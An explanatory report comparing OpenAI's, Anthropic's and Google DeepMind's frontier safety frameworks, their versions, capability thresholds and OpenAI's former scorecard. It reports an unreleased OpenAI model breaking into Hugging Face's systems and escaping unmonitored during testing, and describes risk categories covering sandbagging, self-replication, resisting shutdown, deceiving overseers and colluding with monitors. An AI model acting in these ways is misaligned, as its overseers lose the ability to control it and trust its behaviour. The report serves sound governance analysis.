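# How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework differs from Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks

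## The three policies and the versions in force

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which abilities it would consider dangerous in its most capable ("frontier") models, how it tests for them, and what protections it will have in place before it continues building or releases a model. Three of the longest-running are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose name is also the general term for these policies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Each company wrote its policy voluntarily and can amend it at any time. All three have done so, Anthropic most often, so a statement that was true of one version can be false of the next.

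### A promise with a condition

Each policy centres on a conditional commitment that if a model has a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it takes a certain step. A typical one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to models that can give a novice, meaning anyone with basic technical training in the field, real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Such models require security controls and protections against misuse, and the misuse protections have to be ready before the model goes to anyone outside the company.

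People who disagree about whether or when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what a company should do if it does. Someone who doesn't expect dangerous AI gives up little by signing such a commitment. The company also decides while the question is hypothetical, before it has a finished product waiting to launch.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Until then, its framework had required it to do little more than measure its models. By September 2026, a model called Astra had crossed the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for cyberattack ability.

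Each developer judges whether the conditions in its own commitments are met, and this gets harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Where the idea came from

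The idea of a "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. In such a policy, a developer publicly states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop deploying models, or stop training more powerful ones, until the protections improved. ARC Evals published the proposal in late September 2023, about a week after Anthropic released version 1.0 of its own RSP on September 19. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach.

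OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which acknowledged the organisations that had published Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar policies. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024.

Governments played a large part in this. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and OpenAI presented the beta version of its framework as one way of meeting them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised to publish such frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its update for Paris, OpenAI (2025) cited the Preparedness Framework and said it was working on a revision with refined thresholds and mitigations.

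Anthropic also wanted others to adopt its approach. It wanted the approach to be "exportable", and in October 2024 it said that its goal from the start had been to offer an example others could draw on. OpenAI's later account focuses more on its own planning. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had created the framework as a guide for spotting capability progress and planning its response as new capabilities emerged, well before any model came near the relevant levels.

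### The basic vocabulary

An evaluation tests what a model can do, with tasks such as answering a set of questions, a simulated hacking exercise or a research project. Developers choose tasks whose results should indicate whether a model is near a capability threshold, a described ability that triggers an obligation. A poor result proves little by itself, because the model might have done better with the right prompting. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it try many times and keeping the best answer ("best-of-N"). It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' abilities was low.

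A safeguard is any measure that makes a dangerous ability less likely to lead to harm. Many safeguards guard against misuse by blocking certain answers, vetting customers or monitoring use. OpenAI also plans for a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and for theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In the 2023 beta, OpenAI used "deployment" only for releases with an effect outside the company and "development" for the work of improving a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, distinguishes three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, its own employees use a model for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations get access.

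A rule that applies only at release does not cover a powerful model that a company is running in-house. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it and suitable security controls while OpenAI develops it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

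Since April 2025, OpenAI has defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic used almost the same figures in 2023 to describe catastrophic risk. OpenAI deliberately set the threshold high, and helping a gang rob one bank would fall far below it. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

### Three years of revisions

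Both OpenAI and Anthropic call their policies living documents. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, with eight numbered versions by May 2026. OpenAI has published two versions, the first on December 18, 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The table runs from Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 to OpenAI's announcement of August 2026.

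| Date | Policy and version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 19, 2023 | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | First policy; introduces AI Safety Levels (ASL), numbered sets of safeguards modelled on laboratory biosafety levels |
| Dec 18, 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | First version; rates models from Low to Critical on a scorecard; sets up a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | First version; introduces critical capability levels (CCLs), its term for thresholds |
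| Oct 15, 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Separates capability thresholds from the safeguards they require; lengthens the interval between evaluations |
| Feb 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Recommends security levels for the CCLs; adds an approach to models that might deceive their developers |
| Mar 31, 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
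| Apr 15, 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Keeps only High and Critical; makes AI self-improvement a category of its own; adds Safeguards Reports |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard by amending a footnote |
| Sept 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Adds a CCL for harmful manipulation; extends safety reviews to some large internal deployments |
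| Feb 24, 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | Complete rewrite; introduces Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| Apr 2, 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| Apr 29, 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.2 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in external review |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refines how the company updates risk assessments between reports |
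| Aug 18, 2026 | OpenAI, announcement only | OpenAI says it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework |

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a change matters. RSP 2.2 changed only one footnote, but that footnote defined which potential thieves Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, lowered the security requirement eight days before the company first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model.

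RSP 2.0 grew out of a review of Anthropic's compliance with its first policy. The company found and reported a small number of lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to detect that a model was nearing a threshold before a sixfold increase in scale could take it past. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and more flexibility, so it extended the evaluation interval to six months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but doubling a deadline after missing it shows how easily a developer can loosen rules it sets for itself.

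Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy relies less on fixed rules and more on regular disclosure. Anthropic now publishes Roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Later revisions clarified two points that readers had questioned. The first was a threshold described as AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specifies the pace of capabilities. That is probably the more distant of the two, since progress also depends on computing power and researchers can become twice as productive without doubling it. Anthropic also clarified that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even when the policy does not require it, though this does not commit it to pausing under stated conditions.

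In version 3.2, Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

OpenAI gave three reasons for its one full revision. It expected models to soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so it needed reliable safeguards as well as measurements. It was also releasing models more often and wanted evaluations that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks to validate the quick ones. Finally, it had learned from a year of practice, its own and other companies'. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had earlier said it would release nothing above a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The two labels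 measure slightly different things, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's rating after mitigations, whereas High in version 2 describes what the model can do before anyone adds a safeguard.

### What is in force in December 2026

OpenAI's second revision is still pending. On August 18, 2026, the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which reported that in the preceding weeks an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that preliminary evidence had emerged that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework was under way and described most of the document as dating back to 2023. That description is imprecise, because OpenAI reorganised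 the risk categories and the reports in 2025, although the High and Critical labels do go back to the beta. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the plan more mildly, as one to "evolve" the framework.

The break-in happened during testing, and many of version 2's requirements apply only when OpenAI deploys a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Commitments that depend on a model's estimated capability are vulnerable to this error, because if the estimate is too low, the safeguard is not applied.

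OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which declared on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, still pointed readers to the April 2025 update. The November post describes practices that go further than version 2. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. It believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews such decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee keep their roles.

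Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, is therefore the one in force, and the posts from August to November 2026 are the best guide to what OpenAI does beyond it. OpenAI has also published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, but it does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

This report uses Anthropic's RSP 3.3, effective May 26, 2026. Anthropic revised the policy three times in the three months after version 3.0, so another small revision before the end of the year would not be surprising. For Google DeepMind, the report uses version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 22, 2025. A later amendment is also possible there, since the company has said from the outset that it expects the framework to evolve.

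## How each company defines a dangerous capability

The three companies' labels describe different things. OpenAI's High rating grades one ability of a model, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's ASL-3 refers to the protections under which it can release a model. Google DeepMind's critical capability level (CCL) is a single threshold that a model either has or hasn't reached.

Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from version 3.0 to 3.1 on April 17, and Anthropic's update of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from version 3.3 to 3.4 took effect on July 8. OpenAI's definitions still date from April 2025.

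### What the labels attach to

OpenAI tests models in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold, and a model can reach High in one category but not the others. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in 2025 because it had not used them in its Preparedness work.

OpenAI defines a High capability as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open a new kind of route, with "no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model finds unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and writes working exploits for them without human help, or it devises and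 carries out a new attack strategy from a broad instruction. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, its plain-language summary left out the requirement that the exploits be "of all severity levels", which makes the threshold look slightly lower than it is.

The distinction fits AI self-improvement badly because giving researchers better AI assistants doesn't amplify any existing route to mass casualties. OpenAI treats High self-improvement as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for Critical. High in self-improvement is closer to an early warning than High in biology, which means that the model could already help someone cause severe harm.

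When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023, each number referred to both a class of models and the protections those models needed. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the numbers for protections only and wrote separate capability thresholds to trigger them, so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

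Version 3 further reduced the role of the ASLs. Anthropic still refers to ASL-3 protections for its current models, but it no longer assigns numbered levels to future capabilities. It had found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", and it now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

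One of Anthropic's four current thresholds depends on how an AI system is used as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A model could meet this threshold inside a large AI company, where it might influence the training of its successors, but not in a setting where it has little access. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and Google DeepMind's misuse CCLs do not depend on a model's setting in this way.

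Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each critical capability level (CCL) at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm in that way. Version 3.1 of its framework has five CCLs: one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, one for cyberattacks, one for harmful manipulation and two for AI research. The CCLs don't share a grading scale. The CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs are each called "level 1", but none of them has a level 2.

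Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and cover "significant" harm that is less than severe. The two TCLs concern CBRN weapons and models that might evade oversight. OpenAI uses *tracked* differently, since its Tracked Categories are whole risk areas, while a Google DeepMind TCL is one of the lower thresholds within a risk area.

### The tests a risk must pass

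OpenAI publishes criteria for which risks get High and Critical thresholds in the first place. It credits Meta's framework with informing them. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
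- Severe: a plausible threat model reaches OpenAI's harm floor, for example by killing thousands of people.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using existing tools without frontier AI, such as the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

A terrorist attack with a known pathogen meets these criteria fairly easily, because it is clear how a model could contribute to deaths, experts can write questions about the laboratory work to test models, and the deaths can't be undone. Harm that builds up gradually and that society could correct along the way fails the fifth criterion, however large the total.

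The measurability test is the most debatable of the five because it can keep a risk out of the main system when the science of testing is immature, however large the danger is. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its main categories, pointing out that building a working weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that researchers can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also judged nuclear risks likely to be far more severe than radiological ones. A risk can therefore be among the most serious on OpenAI's list and still have neither a High nor a Critical threshold.

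OpenAI has a second tier, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't pass all five tests. It commits to developing threat models and evaluations for them. One category is nuclear and radiological capability. Another, Long-range Autonomy, is the ability to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, through a long series of actions without human direction. Sandbagging means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers models that can survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Undermining Safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the AI systems that monitor a model, and planting weaknesses in safety code.

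OpenAI lists a "potential" response for each Research Category, and some of these responses affect the Tracked Categories. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI proposes either using a test method that overcomes the sandbagging or making a cautious upper estimate of what the model could really do. If a model can undermine safeguards and is High in any Tracked Category, the case for its safeguards would have to hold up against that ability.

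Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a close equivalent to OpenAI's Research Categories. Google DeepMind's TCL for evasive models covers some of the same behaviour as Undermining Safeguards, but it sets a threshold that triggers regular risk assessments, while Research Categories have no thresholds. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation CCL "exploratory", which is similar in spirit, but that CCL has a definition and a recommended security level like the others. Anthropic created a halfway category in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing without automatically raising safeguards. It made the change because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first set called for ASL-3. OpenAI demoted the same ability to a Research Category six months later. The thresholds in Anthropic's version 3.4 no longer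 include the checkpoint.

Anthropic promises to state its selection criteria in each Risk Report rather than fix them in its policy. Readers get an updated explanation every few months, but they can't hold Anthropic to a stable list of tests as they can with OpenAI.

Anthropic has also moved away from the figures it used in 2023. It now describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm, such as an existential threat or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's floor is much lower and easier to apply. Google DeepMind's scale is unclear at its lower end. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research group, points out that the framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, although that is the only difference between the CBRN TCL and the CCL above it.

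### What each company covers

The table compares the three texts now in force.

| Risk area | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (RSP 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Two thresholds, for non-novel and for novel weapons | One CCL and a lower TCL |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | No threshold of its own | Part of the CBRN thresholds |
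| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | No threshold | One CCL |
| AI research | High and Critical | One threshold with two ways to meet it | Two CCLs |
| Manipulation | None since April 2025 | No threshold | One exploratory CCL |
| Misalignment | Several Research Categories | One threshold, for high-stakes use | One TCL |

The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, the area in which OpenAI declared its first Critical model. The policy doesn't explain the omission. Anthropic can still discuss cyberattacks in a Risk Report, since it treats its listed threats as a minimum. But this is weaker than a threshold, because the company hasn't said in advance what level of ability would worry it.

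Anthropic's framework also gives less attention to nuclear weapons than it used to. A threshold added in March 2025 covered help to state programmes with CBRN weapons, but the current weapons thresholds mention only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where automated research concerns it, but for now it evaluates only the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies with a nuclear threshold.

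The companies' approaches differ most on misalignment. Anthropic asks whether a model in a position of trust could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind asks whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and able enough to get around basic oversight, that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Misalignment was a separate, exploratory part of Google DeepMind's framework until version 3.1, and it now shares a domain with AI research. The GovAI post calls the new definition vague and says this is probably the most important TCL to get right. It's hard to see how a company would show that it can rule something out without first agreeing on which tests count.

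OpenAI addresses misalignment through other risk categories. Its High cyber threshold calls for safeguards against misalignment when a model is used internally at large scale, partly because a model good at hacking could break out of the systems that contain it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post that summarises version 2, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers such safeguards. It also expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI set the thresholds, especially in cyber. The worry has some merit, since a cyber threshold set too high would delay protections against both misalignment and hackers.

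### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's original framework included persuasion as a risk area, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation, which covers largely the same risks.

OpenAI's main reason was that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", though it did not say which of the five tests they fail. It said many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and standards on labelling the origin of AI-made content, which it was supporting. Other parts of the company would deal with the rest. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out using its products to manipulate political views, and its investigators look for influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi put the change at the top of a long list of criticisms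 and objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) described adding this threshold as part of an evidence-based effort to stay ahead of emerging risks. The company told Axios that it was tracking the capability with new evaluations, some of which involve human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

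Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study design in March. Researchers record participants' attitudes on a topic, then randomly assign them to a group without AI, a group with a model that the researchers explicitly steer, or a group with a model that they don't explicitly steer. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and test whether people's behaviour has changed. The study measures both how well the manipulation works (efficacy) and the model's propensity to manipulate. This partly answers the objection that nobody can measure persuasion, though a shift in attitude during an experiment is very different from severe harm across a society.

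OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree mostly about what a framework is for, and less about the facts of manipulation. Google DeepMind acknowledges that research on manipulation as a severe risk is in its infancy, that the harm would unfold slowly, and that society can defend itself. It concludes only that manipulation does not justify security measures that would seriously slow innovation. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test also excludes slow harms that society can defend against. Manipulation belongs in a framework meant to cover any capability that could plausibly lead to severe harm, but OpenAI's choice is consistent if a framework should cover only sudden or irreversible harm. Still, OpenAI could have kept a commitment to study persuasion within its framework by making it a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons, and it gave no reason for not doing so.

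### The biological thresholds side by side

All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, so this is the best area for comparing their wording. The table lists the thresholds roughly from easiest to hardest to reach.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, CBRN TCL | "low to medium resourced actors" | Attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | A world without generative AI |
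| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with basic technical training | To "create known biological or chemical threats" | The tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People "with basic technical backgrounds" | To "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN CCL | "low to medium resourced actors" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
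| OpenAI, Critical | "an expert", or nobody if the model works alone | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the full production of a regulated or novel agent | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team of trained scientists | Work that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |

Based on the wording alone, a model would reach Google DeepMind's TCL first, because it is the only threshold for harm below the severe level. OpenAI's High would probably be next, because it requires only meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic's threshold also requires help with deploying the weapon, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophe. Google DeepMind's CCL depends on expected harm, so the company has to estimate what the model can do, how many people would try to use its help, and how often they would succeed.

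OpenAI's baseline also makes the High threshold easier to reach. OpenAI compares what people can do with the model to what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so everything that chatbots have added since then counts towards the threshold. If OpenAI compared each new model with last year's models, each release might add only a little, and the total could grow very large without any release reaching the threshold.

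OpenAI's tests bring it somewhat closer to Anthropic. Its High threshold mentions only creating a threat, but the tests cover five stages of a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing more of the agent), formulation and release. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more damage. It uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category.

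OpenAI probably has the lower bar for the most advanced weapons too. A model can reach Critical without inventing anything if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making an already regulated agent with no human involved. Anthropic considers a team with perhaps millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and asks whether the model could replace the specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred leading ones. The weapon must also be able to cause an event on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind has no CBRN threshold above its CCL, so it puts a model that can help a novice cause severe harm in the same class as one that can design a new pathogen.

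The companies may not declare these thresholds crossed in the order implied by their written definitions, because each runs its own tests and decides for itself what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help. A cautious company could declare a harder threshold crossed before a less cautious one declares an easier one crossed.

### A laboratory running 2.5 times faster

AI research is the only area where two of the companies put numbers on their thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generational model improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

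Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the acceleration test, progress must be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without significant AI help. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

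Suppose every policy measures progress against 2024, and a laboratory's AI progress is running at 2.5 times its pace that year. A model generation that used to take 20 weeks now takes 8. OpenAI's Critical level requires a generation to take 4 weeks, so the laboratory is well short of it, however long it keeps up its current pace.

Anthropic illustrates a baseline year with a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) in a year. The imaginary laboratory achieves 243-fold (9 to the power of 2.5) and easily passes. Five times the baseline pace would mean about 59,000-fold in a year, so OpenAI's speed test is much harder to meet than Anthropic's.

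The laboratory still has to show what caused the speedup. A baseline year contains two threefold gains, and a year at 2.5 times the pace contains five, which multiply to 243. If AI systems found all three extra gains by improving algorithms, the laboratory crosses Anthropic's threshold. But if two of the extra gains came from buying far more computing power and AI contributed only one, the laboratory would have made four gains without AI, so AI raised its pace by 25 percent, from four gains to five. Progress is just as fast in this case, but the laboratory does not meet the threshold because Anthropic explicitly separates automation from causes such as extra computing power.

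Google DeepMind's "acceleration" critical capability level (CCL) covers a model that has helped speed up AI development, resulting in AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company gives no figure for "substantially", so although a 2.5-fold increase due to AI would surely qualify, whether the 25 percent contribution does is a matter of judgment.

| Threshold | AI supplies all of the speed-up | Computing power supplies most of it |
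|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly crossed | Probably crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed test) | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Crossed | Unclear |

OpenAI's High level depends on whether a model's effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, rather than on speed. One assistant each would roughly double the research staff, and as Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. If AI alone has raised progress 2.5-fold, its contribution is probably worth more than one assistant per researcher. In the second case, AI still doubled the gains from better algorithms, so High is likely too.

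The tests for full automation are separate, because a laboratory can move 2.5 times faster while people still do essential parts of the work. The companies treat cost differently in these tests. If AI systems could do all the research at three times the cost of the human staff, Anthropic would count its threshold as met. Google DeepMind probably would not, because its "automation" CCL requires a model to replace any team working on AI capabilities at "approximately comparable" cost. OpenAI sets no cost limit for a superhuman research agent.

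The baseline for a 2.5-fold speedup also matters. Suppose progress would have slowed to 40 percent of its old rate because the easy discoveries had run out, and AI brought it back to the old rate. AI has then made the laboratory 2.5 times faster than it would have been, but progress is no quicker than in 2024. Anthropic excluded this case in July 2026, arguing that if progress is only constant, there is good reason to expect the trend to continue and not accelerate. OpenAI's speed test and Google DeepMind's acceleration CCL also exclude it, since both compare progress with the past. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That could mean nearly twice as fast as without AI, so it does not settle whether progress has doubled against Anthropic's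 historical baseline.

The companies also differ on when they can call a threshold crossed. OpenAI's speed test requires several months of sustained results, and Google DeepMind's acceleration CCL requires that the speed-up has already happened. Google DeepMind may judge this partly from its own research progress, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Anthropic's test includes a doubling that it "observes or expects", so it can act before the results arrive. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected future models. Acting early is safer if the forecast is right, since waiting for months of sustained acceleration could leave little time to prepare.

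OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, suggests that the industry base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". A threshold like this would apply to the whole model instead of one risk area, which makes it closer to Anthropic's original ASLs than to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. It would also be easier to compare across companies than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance". But a perplexity score doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, so developers would still need tests for each danger.

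## OpenAI's risk scorecard and the reports that replaced it

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI recorded how each model measured against its risk thresholds in a table of grades called the Scorecard. Since then, it has based its release decisions on two internal documents, a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections around it work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind write similar documents, but on different schedules and for different readers.

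### How the scorecard worked

OpenAI planned to grade its models in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Autonomy included a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and do AI research with little human direction. The grades in each category were Low, Medium, High and Critical, with Low meaning the risk was not yet a significant problem.

On the persuasion scale, a Low model wrote text about as convincing as a low-quality article, and a Medium model matched an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A High model had the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. In the CBRN category, a model was Low if it was no more useful than a textbook or a search engine, Medium if it helped people who were already experts, High if it helped someone who had taken an introductory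 biology course, and Critical if it could help anyone. High and Critical also covered models that helped experts invent new threats. In the text archived by AGORA, OpenAI called its estimates of the thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

OpenAI graded each category twice, so a full scorecard had eight grades. For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI tested the most dangerous version of the model it could produce, with no protections. It gave the model prompts written for the task and trained copies of it further (fine-tuning) for a particular kind of misuse. For the post-mitigation score, it ran the same tests on the model with its protections in place.

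Three rules depended on the grades:

- If a model was High or Critical before mitigations, OpenAI had to strengthen its security to stop anyone stealing it.
- OpenAI could release a model only if it was Medium or below after mitigations.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it was High or below after mitigations, although work that made the model safer could continue.

A High or Critical score in any one category was enough to trigger these rules, because OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different fields improve at different speeds. In practice, a model's highest category score was its overall score, so a model that was Low in three categories and High in the fourth counted as High. The rules also applied when OpenAI merely forecast that a model would reach High or Critical, because measures such as better security take time to put in place.

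OpenAI intended to update the scorecard often. It promised new tests whenever a model's abilities changed by more than a trivial amount, including whenever its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. A Preparedness team ran the tests and was required to send the company's leadership and board a monthly report. OpenAI also promised that independent auditors would check the results by reproducing them or reviewing the methods.

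According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Scoring an imaginary model

Suppose OpenAI had finished a model called Kestrel in 2024, while the scorecard was in use. Its grades might have looked like this.

| Category | What Kestrel can do without protections | Grade before mitigations | Grade after mitigations |
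|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Lets skilled attackers turn a known flaw into an attack in under half the usual time | Medium | Medium |
| CBRN | Gives real help with a known threat to someone with basic training in biology | High | Medium |
| Persuasion | Writes text as convincing as a typical op-ed | Medium | Medium |
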